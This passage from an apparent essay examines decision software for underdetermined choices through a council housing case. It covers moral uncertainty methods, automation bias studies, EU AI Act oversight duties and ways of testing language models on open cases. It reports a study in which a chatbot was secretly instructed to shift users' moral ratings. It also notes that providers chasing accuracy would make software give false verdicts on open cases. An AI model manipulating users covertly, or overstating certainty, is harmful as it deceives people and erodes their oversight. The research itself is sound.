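The shortlist of A and B differs from a prediction set. Only one level of support in a prediction set is the tenant's true level, and the rest are mistakes that a better model might remove. A and B can both be permissible choices, in which case even a better model would not show that either was a mistake. The 90% guarantee also requires past cases with known right answers, but for the flat, the council has only records of what officers decided. A conformal set would therefore list the applicants whom officers would probably choose, and it might include D if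 many officers had wrongly housed people like D.

### Weighing moral views by their probability

An officer may also be unsure which moral view is correct. Suppose she is 60% confident that only need should count and 40% confident that only benefit should. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule for such cases called maximising expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option on a given view is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is correct. The rule multiplies it by the person's confidence in the view and adds up the results:

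expected choiceworthiness of an option = Σ (confidence in view *i*) × (choiceworthiness on view *i*).

If the scores for need and benefit measure choiceworthiness on the two views, A gets 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70 and B gets 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.62, so the officer should choose A.

A weight of 0.6 on need gives the same totals, but it measures how much need matters, while the 60% measures how sure the officer is that only need matters. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects that some designers treat moral disagreement as uncertainty about which single theory is correct, when morality itself may be complex. An officer who is certain that both values matter has no such probability to enter, so software that requires one will force her to make it up.

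The argument for the rule is that people already handle uncertainty about facts this way. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is certain that eating a chicken would be wrong if chickens are persons, but doesn't know whether they are. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken.

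This is a good reason to use the same decision rule for both kinds of uncertainty, but the display should still show them separately. Sophie would consult a biologist about chickens' experiences and a philosopher about personhood, so she needs to know which uncertainty matters to her decision.

A larger problem is that the rule requires comparing choiceworthiness across views. In the calculation for the flat, one point of need on the first view counted as much as one point of benefit on the second. If a point of benefit counted twice as much as a point of need, B would lead by 0.94 to 0.86. The result changes at 1.5 times, and the officer's confidence levels don't determine the correct rate. MacAskill and colleagues argue that such comparisons are often meaningful and that people can judge them partly by intuitions about cases, but they accept that some views may not be comparable.

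For views that are not comparable, they propose rescaling each one so that its scores have the same variance (a measure of spread), which gives each view a similar influence. However, if the software rescales using only the applicants on the list, an applicant with no chance of the flat can change the result, as C did by withdrawing when the council rescaled its scores. With only A and B on the list, the two views have equal variances, and A wins. Suppose F then applies, with a need of 0 and a benefit of 0.60. F has a weaker claim than B on both values, but adding F spreads out the need scores much more than the benefit scores. Rescaling therefore shrinks the gap between A and B on need, and B wins. Rescaling over every option that might arise would prevent this, but nobody can list them all.

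The comparison matters even more when a view absolutely forbids something. In another of the book's examples, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and 1% confident in a view that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If the second view makes the lie infinitely wrong, lying has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so Doug must let the ten people die because of a view he thinks is almost certainly false.

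That calculation depends on the two views agreeing about how much a life matters. If they agree instead about how wrong a lie is, then saving lives is only a tie-breaker on the absolutist view, and Doug should lie under the rule. MacAskill and colleagues find the first comparison more natural, but they suggest that Doug should give some credence to each, and even a small credence in the second makes lying the right choice. They also point out that infinite values cause the same trouble in decisions about facts, where nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution.

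The rule can also allow for underdetermination, where a moral view's ranking of options has gaps. A coherent completion of the view fills those gaps without changing the rankings it already contains. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that one option is more appropriate than another if it has higher expected choiceworthiness under every coherent completion of every view the person takes seriously.

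Suppose the officer is 80% confident in the council's view, which permits any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and 20% confident that only need counts. If points on the two views are comparable, A scores 0.66 to B's 0.64 at the lower weight and 0.74 to B's 0.60 at the upper one. A therefore wins, even though the view she finds more plausible does not rank A above B. If her confidence in the need-only view fell below about 17%, there would again be no winner.

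Moral uncertainty can settle a choice that would be underdetermined if the decision-maker were certain of the council's view. Letting it do so is reasonable when someone is deciding about her own life, but when the council is allocating a flat, the software should include only doubts that the committee has discussed and recorded. Otherwise an officer could use her private confidence in a rejected view to bypass the limits on the weights.

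Requiring completions to agree can leave a system without a verdict even when the user is almost certain of one view. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 99.99% confident in utilitarianism and 0.01% confident that benefits to different people can never be compared. She can save a hundred lives or prevent one other person's headache. Under some completions of the second view, preventing the headache has enormous value, so the test returns no verdict. They avoid this by treating the two views as incomparable and rescaling each completion by its variance, after which saving the lives always comes out best. Without this step, software may almost never identify a best option.

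### The moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) avoids comparing points across moral views. It uses an imagined parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. Bostrom (2009) had described the idea informally as "a kind of metaphor".

Newberry and Ord tentatively favour a voting system in which the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The delegates' belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority, and the actual rule prevents a very unpopular option from winning by luck. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary and can be assumed not to.

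The officer's parliament has 60 delegates who care only about need and 40 who care only about benefit. If A and B are the only applicants, A wins by 60 votes to 40, however much is at stake for the minority. Suppose a third applicant, G, scores 0.75 for need and 0.60 for benefit. If nobody compromises, the delegates expect a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. That lottery is worth 0.74 to the need delegates and 0.56 to the benefit delegates. Both groups would do better with G, so they have a reason to compromise. Maximising expected choiceworthiness still selects A, by 0.70 to 0.69.

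Newberry and Ord consider this readiness to compromise an advantage of the parliament. They compare methods using the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, 30% confident that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% confident that all animals count, and 20% confident in a rule against eating pork. She orders the pork pie if she follows her most probable view, and linguine with clams if she chooses the meal most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think both the parliament and expected choiceworthiness would plausibly recommend lentil curry, because it isn't seriously objectionable on any view, although the example doesn't contain enough detail to prove this.

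The parliament doesn't need an exchange rate between views, but its result depends on the voting system, on how well the delegates bargain, and on which decisions they consider together. If they vote on each flat separately, a group cannot give up a flat it cares little about in return for one it cares more about. The council may then make a series of choices that is worse, on every view, than another available series. A single vote on all future flats would solve this, but Newberry and Ord accept that such a vote would be intractably complex. Choices between pairs can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as they can under any majority rule.

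Both methods almost always name a winner, even when the winner depends on assumptions that the officer has never considered. The software should therefore print the result with the conditions that would change it:

"With 60% confidence in the need-only view, A comes first. B would come first if your confidence fell below 50%, or if a point of benefit mattered more than 1.5 times as much as a point of need. If G were also available, a bargaining-based method would probably select G."

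The officer can then see whether the result relies on something she believes or on a setting that somebody chose for her.

### When the possible outcomes are themselves unranked

So far, uncertainty about facts and unranked values have been separate problems. They combine when someone must choose between gambles and no permissible weighting settles how to rank the possible outcomes. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) introduced a puzzle of this kind, and Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents it using two closed boxes.

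One box contains a voucher for a skiing holiday and the other a voucher for a beach holiday. A fair coin toss determined which voucher went in the larger box and which in the regular one. You do not prefer either holiday to the other, and adding $20 to one of them would not change that. Somebody now adds $20 to the larger box. Do you have to take the larger box?

Four plausible principles cannot all be true here.

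1. Without the $20, both boxes offer the same holidays with the same chances, so you should be indifferent between the boxes.
2. However the coin landed, the larger box is better with the $20 than without it. So you should prefer it with the $20.
3. If you prefer one option to a second, and are indifferent between the second and a third, you should prefer the first to the third. So you should prefer the larger box with the $20 to the regular box.
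4. If you know that you would not prefer what is in one box to what is in the other, however the coin landed, reason cannot require you to prefer that box. You do know this, because you don't prefer skiing plus $20 to the beach, or the beach plus $20 to skiing.

Hare cautiously favours taking the larger box. According to Doody, Hare argues that anything you can say for the regular box applies equally to the larger one, and the larger one also contains $20. Opponents reject the first principle. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, for example, objects that a rule requiring the larger box goes beyond what people care about, which is getting something of value. Doody thinks the best reason for accepting the first principle is also a reason to reject the fourth, and vice versa. Doody therefore looks for an impossibility result that does not depend on either principle.

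A designer may take a side in this dispute without noticing. Suppose one of A and B lives in North hostel and the other in South, and the council has to promise the flat to one hostel before it knows who lives where. The two arrangements are equally likely. North offers furniture that would raise its resident's benefit by 0.05. The software described earlier in this case calculates each hostel's expected total under every permissible weight. North leads by 0.67 to 0.64 at a weight of 0.4 and by 0.68 to 0.66 at 0.6, so the software reports North as the winner.

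If the software instead compared the outcomes for each arrangement separately, it would report that neither hostel is better, because in both arrangements the hostel with furniture is not better than the one without it.

For this choice, the council should accept North's offer. A and B each have an even chance of the flat whichever hostel the council picks, and each would rather win it with furniture. Before they know the result, neither has any reason to prefer South. *Take the sugar* prompted further work on rules of this kind, and *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) refines Hare's rule by using all the coherent completions of a person's preferences.

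The verdict holds only while the council doesn't know where A lives. If it phoned to find out, it would be choosing between A and B again, whatever the answer. The council might still want to call, so that it can decide whom to house instead of leaving that to chance. The software should report both facts: "North is the better choice if you decide now. If you first find out who lives there, neither hostel will be better."

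### A display rule for each cause

The four causes of a missing verdict can occur in any combination, so the display should list each on its own line. It should begin with missing facts, because a phone call or a medical report may be enough to settle the choice. Averaging is especially risky when people disagree. If three committee members want a weight of 0.42 on need and four want 0.58, the average is about 0.51, which puts A narrowly ahead. Nobody proposed that weight, and the average hides that three members would choose B.

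| Cause | What to display | Example for the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | The range or frequency, and any finding that would settle the choice | "Ask whether a support worker trained in A's illness is available. If so, A comes first." |
| Moral uncertainty | Each view, the user's confidence in it, how the method compares the views, and what would reverse the result | "A comes first at 60% confidence in the need-only view, if a point on each view matters equally. Below 50%, B does." |
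| Disagreement between people | Each position, who holds it and why, with no average | "Three members would choose B and four would choose A. They disagree about how much need should count." |
| Underdetermination | The options that remain and what each gives up, with no probability or confidence figure | "The council's reasons permit choosing A or B. Learning B's exact benefit is not expected to change this." |

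## Keeping the judgement with the person

Even when a council assigns the choice between A and B to a housing officer, the software can still determine the outcome. Suppose the software names A, and the officer opens A's file, finds nothing wrong and signs the offer. She had the authority to choose B, but the result is the same as if nobody had looked. Kozlovski writes that Herbert, the hiring executive who could not see how his program reached its recommendations, became a messenger for its verdict. The officer also became a messenger, although she had access to all the information she needed.

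### Why ratification is hard to notice

When a choice has a right answer, mistakes eventually expose people who approve every recommendation. A radiologist who signs off on whatever the software reports will eventually send home a patient with cancer, and the hospital can then check how long the radiologist spent on the scan.

When reasons do not settle a choice, its outcome cannot show whether the officer judged well. If applicant A settles in well, B might have done so too. If A loses the tenancy, the forecast may have been too hopeful, but B was still not the better choice on what the council knew. An officer who compares the applicants for an hour and one who glances at A's name for four seconds may both house A, and no later event will show which of them considered the choice carefully.

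The officer may not notice either. People usually check a recommendation by looking for a reason to reject it. A's file contains no such reason because A is a permissible choice, but B's file would have passed the same check. She has established that A is acceptable without asking why the flat should go to A rather than B.

An officer's rate of agreement with the software also doesn't show whether she is ratifying its choices or making her own. If the software chose between applicants A and B by tossing a coin, an officer who ignored its choice would match it about half the time, whatever her own leanings. Matching it in 95 cases out of 100 would then be a clear sign that she was ratifying its choices. But if the software always names the applicant in greater need, an officer who has thought hard and decided to put need first will also match it.

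### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that can result. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice despite having evidence against it, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the software did not prompt them. An officer who never asks whether A's medical report is out of date, because no warning appeared on the screen, makes an error of omission.

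In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review of clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the error rate does not describe any real product, but the experiment shows that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions.

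People also defer more when advice is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. If that pattern holds generally, underdetermined choices are close to the worst case for deference. The officer can verify A's circumstances but not that A is the better applicant, because that isn't true.

### Making people think before they see advice

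Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", which interrupts a quick judgement so that the user has to think. They analysed 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

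- **On demand:** the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- **Update:** the participant answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- **Wait:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% if the design forced them to think first, and 49% if they had no AI. Forcing reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. But across all the questions, people did about equally well with and without forcing (57% and 56%), so those who had to think first must have done somewhat worse when the AI was right.

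The experiment found no significant differences between the three designs, so it doesn't show that stating a view first works better than waiting. But the more people liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI misled them. A council that chooses its interface by asking officers which one they prefer may therefore choose the one that makes ratification easiest. On questions where the AI misled people, forcing significantly improved results on the full task of finding and replacing the ingredient only for those who enjoy effortful thinking.

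### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Cognitive forcing delays the recommendation, but "evaluative AI" can omit it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes software that filters out unlikely options, then lets the user choose which of the others to examine and request the evidence for and against each. This closely resembles a screen that removes C and D and shows what the council gains and loses by choosing A or B.

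Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The software measured how strongly each feature *x* of a house, such as its age, supported each price band *h*:

weight of evidence = log [P(*x* given *h*) / P(*x* given not *h*)].

A positive number supports the band and a negative one counts against it. One group saw the software's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three bands. The software was wrong about half of the 12 houses.

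| What participants saw | Agreed with the software when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against every band | 53% | 24% |

Evidence about every band also produced slightly better-calibrated answers and took no longer. But the benefit depends on how often the software is wrong. Compared with a prediction, the evidence prevented about 21 wrong agreements per 100 cases in which the software was wrong, but added about 7 wrong disagreements per 100 cases in which the software was right. If those rates held, a plain prediction would lead to fewer errors once the software was right more than about 76% of the time. For one house, the evidence pointed to the wrong band, and everyone in a smaller follow-up group who saw all the evidence chose that band.

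A later experiment looked at how much evidence people require. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Suppose that half of the themes are real. Someone who accepts 80% of the real themes and 40% of the false ones is right 70% of the time. So is someone who accepts 60% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones, but the second person demands more evidence. The experiment measured this threshold as

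*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)],

where *H* and *F* are the shares of real and false themes accepted, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The first person has a *c* of −0.29 and the second has +0.29.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but a recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with having no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The threshold still fell by 0.21 when people could explore other interpretations alongside the recommendation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people working alone. They took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation.

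For the council, this means a balanced table beneath a recommended name may not undo the name's influence. The evidence is still thin, since Miller is an author of both tests and the participants were members of the public. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also warns that evaluative AI takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

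### When a person and software work together

Someone could object that the council should worry less about keeping people involved and more about whether their involvement helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did better than either alone when the person was stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

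The same team has since automated the analysis and limited it to generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

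These averages support removing the person from some tasks, such as forecasting whether a tenant will fall behind on rent, if the software forecasts better alone. They do not support removing her from the choice between A and B, because showing that the software chooses better alone would require a score, and no score ranks one permissible applicant above the other.

Dividing the work between people and software looks more promising than having both do the same task. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better where each handled different parts of the work, although this comparison is exploratory and doesn't establish a cause. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who researches military teams of people and machines, suggested a similar division at a panel summarised by Woodcock (2023), in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*. Software can calculate how safe the troops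 would be and how effective the mission would be under each plan, while the commander decides how much risk the mission is worth. For the flat, the software would estimate benefits and apply the permissible weights, and people would decide between A and B.

### Moral advice from chatbots

Advice also influences moral judgements. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for or against the sacrifice depending on how the question was worded. The researchers then showed one of its answers to people in the United States who had to judge a dilemma in which a runaway trolley would kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop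 it by pushing a stranger into its path.

In the bridge version, 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger after ChatGPT had advised it, and 25% approved after ChatGPT had advised against it. The advice had a similar effect when it was attributed to an unnamed moral advisor. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. They can't all have been right, because the judgements they said they would have made without it also differed according to the advice they had seen.

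The analysis kept only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly identify both the advice and its source. These people had paid attention to the advice, so its effect on everybody may be smaller. Because every participant received advice, the experiment measures the difference between the effects of opposite recommendations, but not how far either one moved people from their own view.

In a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible. They analysed 1,269 people who judged the bridge case, some of whom saw the advice without its argument. When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger, 70% agreed if it gave an argument and 77% if it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people find a dilemma unpleasant, use any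 advice as an easy way out, and rationalise their judgement afterwards. If they are right, asking the software to justify "A" will not make the officer think harder about B.

In two studies with 1,925 people in total, Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's, but not for every decision. It had especially little influence on decisions based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of making a wrong decision were more likely to be influenced, while trust in AI did not explain the difference. An anxious officer may therefore follow the software's advice even if she doesn't trust it.

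Conversation may have more lasting effects. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, ratings the chatbot had tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people it had pushed towards strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings after neutral conversations hardly changed.

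Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, some of this change could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the next time. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this, since their starting ratings averaged between five and six. Teng and colleagues say their further analyses rule out regression to the mean. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, from which the researchers infer that they were unaware of the manipulation, but nobody asked them directly. The result needs to be replicated in a larger study before a council relies on it.

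### How far the evidence carries over

The mammogram, meal, house-price and word experiments all had correct answers, and the meta-analyses measured performance on tasks that researchers could score. Their accuracy figures therefore don't apply to the choice between A and B. Le and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean agreeing with software that is wrong, so agreeing with software that names A, a permissible applicant, doesn't count. The weight-of-evidence formula doesn't transfer either because, like a prediction set, it requires past cases with known right answers.

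The evidence about how people reached their decisions can carry over. People took mental shortcuts when a suggestion appeared, and recommendations made them accept a conclusion on less evidence. Neither tendency obviously depends on there being a right answer. The council can also apply the accuracy results directly to questions that do have right answers, such as whether B still has a hostel bed.

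The trolley and immorality studies come closer because they concern moral judgement, but they did not test for underdetermination. Many utilitarians think that pushing the stranger is right and many Kantians think it is wrong, so the bridge case may have a right answer that people disagree about. The case also suggests that advice does not always matter most when reasons are balanced. In Krügel and colleagues' 2023 experiment, advice reversed the majority view in the bridge case, although most people normally disapprove of pushing. The evidence of influence was weaker in the switch case, which Krügel and colleagues consider more ambiguous.

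### Designing the officer's decision

The council first has to decide when the software should show advice. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) recommends that reasoning tools be "pre-conclusive", meaning they assist the user's thinking but stop short of a conclusion. The software can follow this completely for A and B by never suggesting either one. It should still show the officer early that C and D are ruled out. If the council insists on a suggested name, the software should hide it until the officer has recorded her own view.

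Stating a view first can do harm in tasks with right answers. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who had already made a provisional decision were less likely to use the AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate. An officer loses nothing by ignoring the advice when it is only a name chosen from two permissible applicants. She could still become attached to her first impression, so the software should next show her what the other applicant would lose. It should also let her answer "no leaning", because forcing her to pick would record a preference she may not have, as it did in the kidney surveys.

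She should write her reason before any advice appears, because a reason written afterwards may be a rationalisation. Writing probably helps too. Le and colleagues collected written explanations from a separate group of participants because they expected having to explain an answer to change how people reached it. The software must not draft the reason for her, because a fluent paragraph about A's need would look the same whether or not she had compared the applicants.

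B needs a way to contest the decision before A signs the tenancy. B can challenge a fact, the range of weights, the exclusion of relevant considerations, or a failure to follow the procedure. A second officer should review the case without seeing which applicant the first one chose. If she would choose B, that does not prove the first officer wrong, because both choices were permissible. But if it turns out that the first officer never considered B, the council should decide again, even though A may still win.

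All of this takes time. At a panel summarised by Woodcock, Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, said that having one, three or five hours for a decision changes how a person can interact with the software. If a busy officer has only about 22 minutes for each case, and examining evidence without a recommendation takes two-thirds longer, as it did in Benk and Miller's puzzles, a 15-minute review becomes 25 minutes and she falls behind. Adding more prompts could make this worse. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much disruption increases mental load and can reduce performance. If the officer can't keep up, the council should hire another or settle some of the cases by a published lottery, which is fairer to B than a signature from someone who had no time to read the file.

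### A record that explains the choice

A decision record should let the officer, or whoever replaces her, explain months later why A got the flat. The example assumes that the council publicly committed in January to putting need first when its reasons permit choosing either applicant, unless the officer finds a good reason to depart from that priority.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The housing officer, under authority from the housing committee |
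| Facts, with source and date | A sleeps in a car (outreach visit, 2 May). B has a hostel bed (hostel manager, 3 May). |
| Software's result | Neither A nor B wins across the whole range of weights on need, from 0.4 to 0.6. C and D are excluded. |
| Source of the range | Housing committee, with the minutes and the software version |
| Officer's first view | "Leaning towards A, who has nowhere to sleep." Entered at 10.05, before any advice |
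| Advice seen afterwards | The case for each applicant, with no name recommended |
| What decided the choice | The January commitment to need |
| Reasons considered for departing from it | B's risk of relapse while waiting for treatment. The clinic can see B next week, so the officer kept to the commitment. |
| What B loses | A permanent home and treatment from the building's own staff |
| What would have changed the result | B losing the hostel bed |
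| How to contest it | Review by a second officer if B asks within 14 days. The flat stays empty until then. |

The officer can then tell B: "The council's reasons allowed us to offer the flat to either you or A. We offered it to A because the council decided in January to put need first in such cases. We considered your risk of relapse, and the clinic can see you next week. If any of this is wrong, you can ask for a review." B may still think the January commitment was a mistake, but now knows to take that complaint to the committee.

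This makes the officer answerable for the choice, but it does not prove that she thought carefully. She could type "leaning towards A" in every case, and the council would have to read a sample of records to find out.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

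- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor how it works
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

An officer may have every power on this list and still sign whatever name appears. Article 14 requires the system to make judgement possible, but it does not require her to form a view. The duty about interpretation is more useful for underdetermined choices. An officer can easily misread a bare "A" as a finding that A has the stronger claim, so a provider has a good argument for reporting when no option has the strongest claim, although Article 14 does not mention such cases.

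If the council were in the EU, whether the Act covered its software would depend on how the software works. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, and its preamble mentions housing assistance. The preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people from the definition of an AI system, and a formula with weights set by a committee may fit that description. A model that learned from past tenancies to predict each applicant's benefit would be much more likely to count as an AI system.

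The high-risk duties for listed uses like this one were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It also moved the high-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

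## Testing a system, and how language models have done

A provider may say that its software reports when no applicant has the strongest claim. The council cannot check this by testing the software only on A and B, because a program that never picked a winner would also pass. The council needs to test many cases, including some with a clear winner, and people have to decide the right output for each case before they see the software's output.

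### Building a set of cases

The housing committee can mark the cases itself or appoint a panel. Each member first works alone and records one of four answers: one applicant wins, the applicants are equally good, a fact is missing, or the case is open, meaning that either choice would be reasonable. The members then compare answers and argue about the differences. Suppose they mark 230 cases and still disagree about 30. A better argument might settle those 30, so the tester should leave them out of the main score rather than count them as open, and report separately what the software does with them.

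A conflict between two principles is not enough to mark a case as open, though checking for one would take less work than using a panel. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Maarten Buyl and colleagues use "discretion" to mean the latitude that people and models have when they judge which of two answers is better or safer. They say that judges need discretion when the principles conflict or don't decide the matter. Wang objects that their definition of conflict is essentially Pareto optimality, which does not show that a choice is underdetermined. Applicants B and D, for example, each do better than the other on one value, yet B wins at every weight the council considers reasonable. A test that marked this case as open would penalise software for correctly choosing B.

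The set should contain altered versions of the same cases as well as different ones.

| Test | Example from the flat | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | B against D | B wins |
| Open case | A against B | No applicant wins |
| Small improvement | A's need rises from 0.90 to 0.92 | Still no winner |
| Large improvement | A's benefit rises from 0.40 to 0.55 | A wins |
| Equal claims | Two applicants with identical circumstances | Equally good |
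| Missing fact | The tester removes A's medical report | A request for the report |
| Swapped order | B's details come before A's | The same as before |
| Reworded prompt | "Applicant 1" and "Applicant 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | The same as before |

A system, like a survey respondent, could pass the small-improvement test by failing to detect the improvement, so the tester should also check that it always picks the improved A over the original.

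The last two rows matter most for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. They concluded that earlier claims about those judgements do not hold up, because the way researchers presented the options had biased the results. A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should run each prompt several times.

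Some test cases should have more than two options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) adds alternatives to 307 moral dilemmas and reports that people and models consistently preferred the compromises. That preference is often sensible, but it would be a mistake with the compromise applicant E, who does not come first at any permissible weight. A test that compares only two applicants at a time would not reveal the mistake.

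### Two errors, and why accuracy hides one of them

A system can give a verdict where there is none, or give no verdict where there is one. Call the first error a false verdict and the second a missing verdict. (It can also name the wrong winner, which testers already know how to count.)

Suppose the panel marks 50 of the 200 remaining cases as open and finds a winner in the other 150. The system flags 30 cases as open, including 12 of the panel's 50. Suppose also that whenever the panel and the system both name a winner, they name the same one.

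| | Panel marks the case as open | Panel finds a winner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the case as open | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| System names a winner | 38 | 132 | 170 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The system gives false verdicts in 38 of the 50 open cases (76%). Of its 30 flags, 18 (60%) are wrong because they are missing verdicts. It is right in 144 of the 200 cases, 12 open and 132 settled, so its accuracy is 72%.

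A system that never flags anything would be right in all 150 cases with a winner and wrong in all 50 open ones, giving it an accuracy of 75%. Because most of the cases have winners, a system gains more accuracy by always being decisive than by sometimes spotting an open case. A provider that tried to maximise accuracy would therefore remove the flag, and the software would then misrepresent every open case in the set.

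One remedy is to score the two groups of cases separately and average the results. The system is right in 24% of the open cases and 88% of the others, for an average of 56%. A system that flagged no cases, or all of them, would get one group entirely right and the other entirely wrong, for an average of 50%. The system's 30 flags included 12 open cases, while 30 flags placed at random would include seven or eight on average. But 50 open cases are too few for a precise result, and the 95% confidence interval for the 24% runs from about 14% to 37%.

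Averaging treats a given error rate as equally bad in both groups, which the council may not accept. After a false verdict, an officer tells B that A had the stronger claim when A did not. After a missing verdict, an officer spends time on a settled case and may give the flat to someone with a weaker claim. If a false verdict is *c* times as bad as a missing one, the total harm is

- 38*c* + 18 for the system
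- 50*c* for software that never flags
- 150 for software that flags everything.

The system does the least harm of the three when *c* is between 1.5 and about 3.5, so the committee does not need to agree on an exact value. If its members think that anything from 2 to 3 is reasonable, the system does the least harm at every value in that range.

The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how many open cases the tester includes. Here a quarter of the cases are open. If only 50 in 1,000 of the council's real cases were open and the system had the same error rates within each group, it would flag 12 open cases and 114 settled ones. About 90% of its flags would then be wrong, and officers would soon learn to ignore them. A provider should therefore report the error rate within each group, and the council should combine those rates with its own estimate of how common open cases are.

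### Nine language models and one kidney

In the most relevant published test of language models, Dickerson and colleagues asked nine models to allocate a kidney. They used cases from three of the earlier studies of human judgements so that they could compare the models' answers with people's. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

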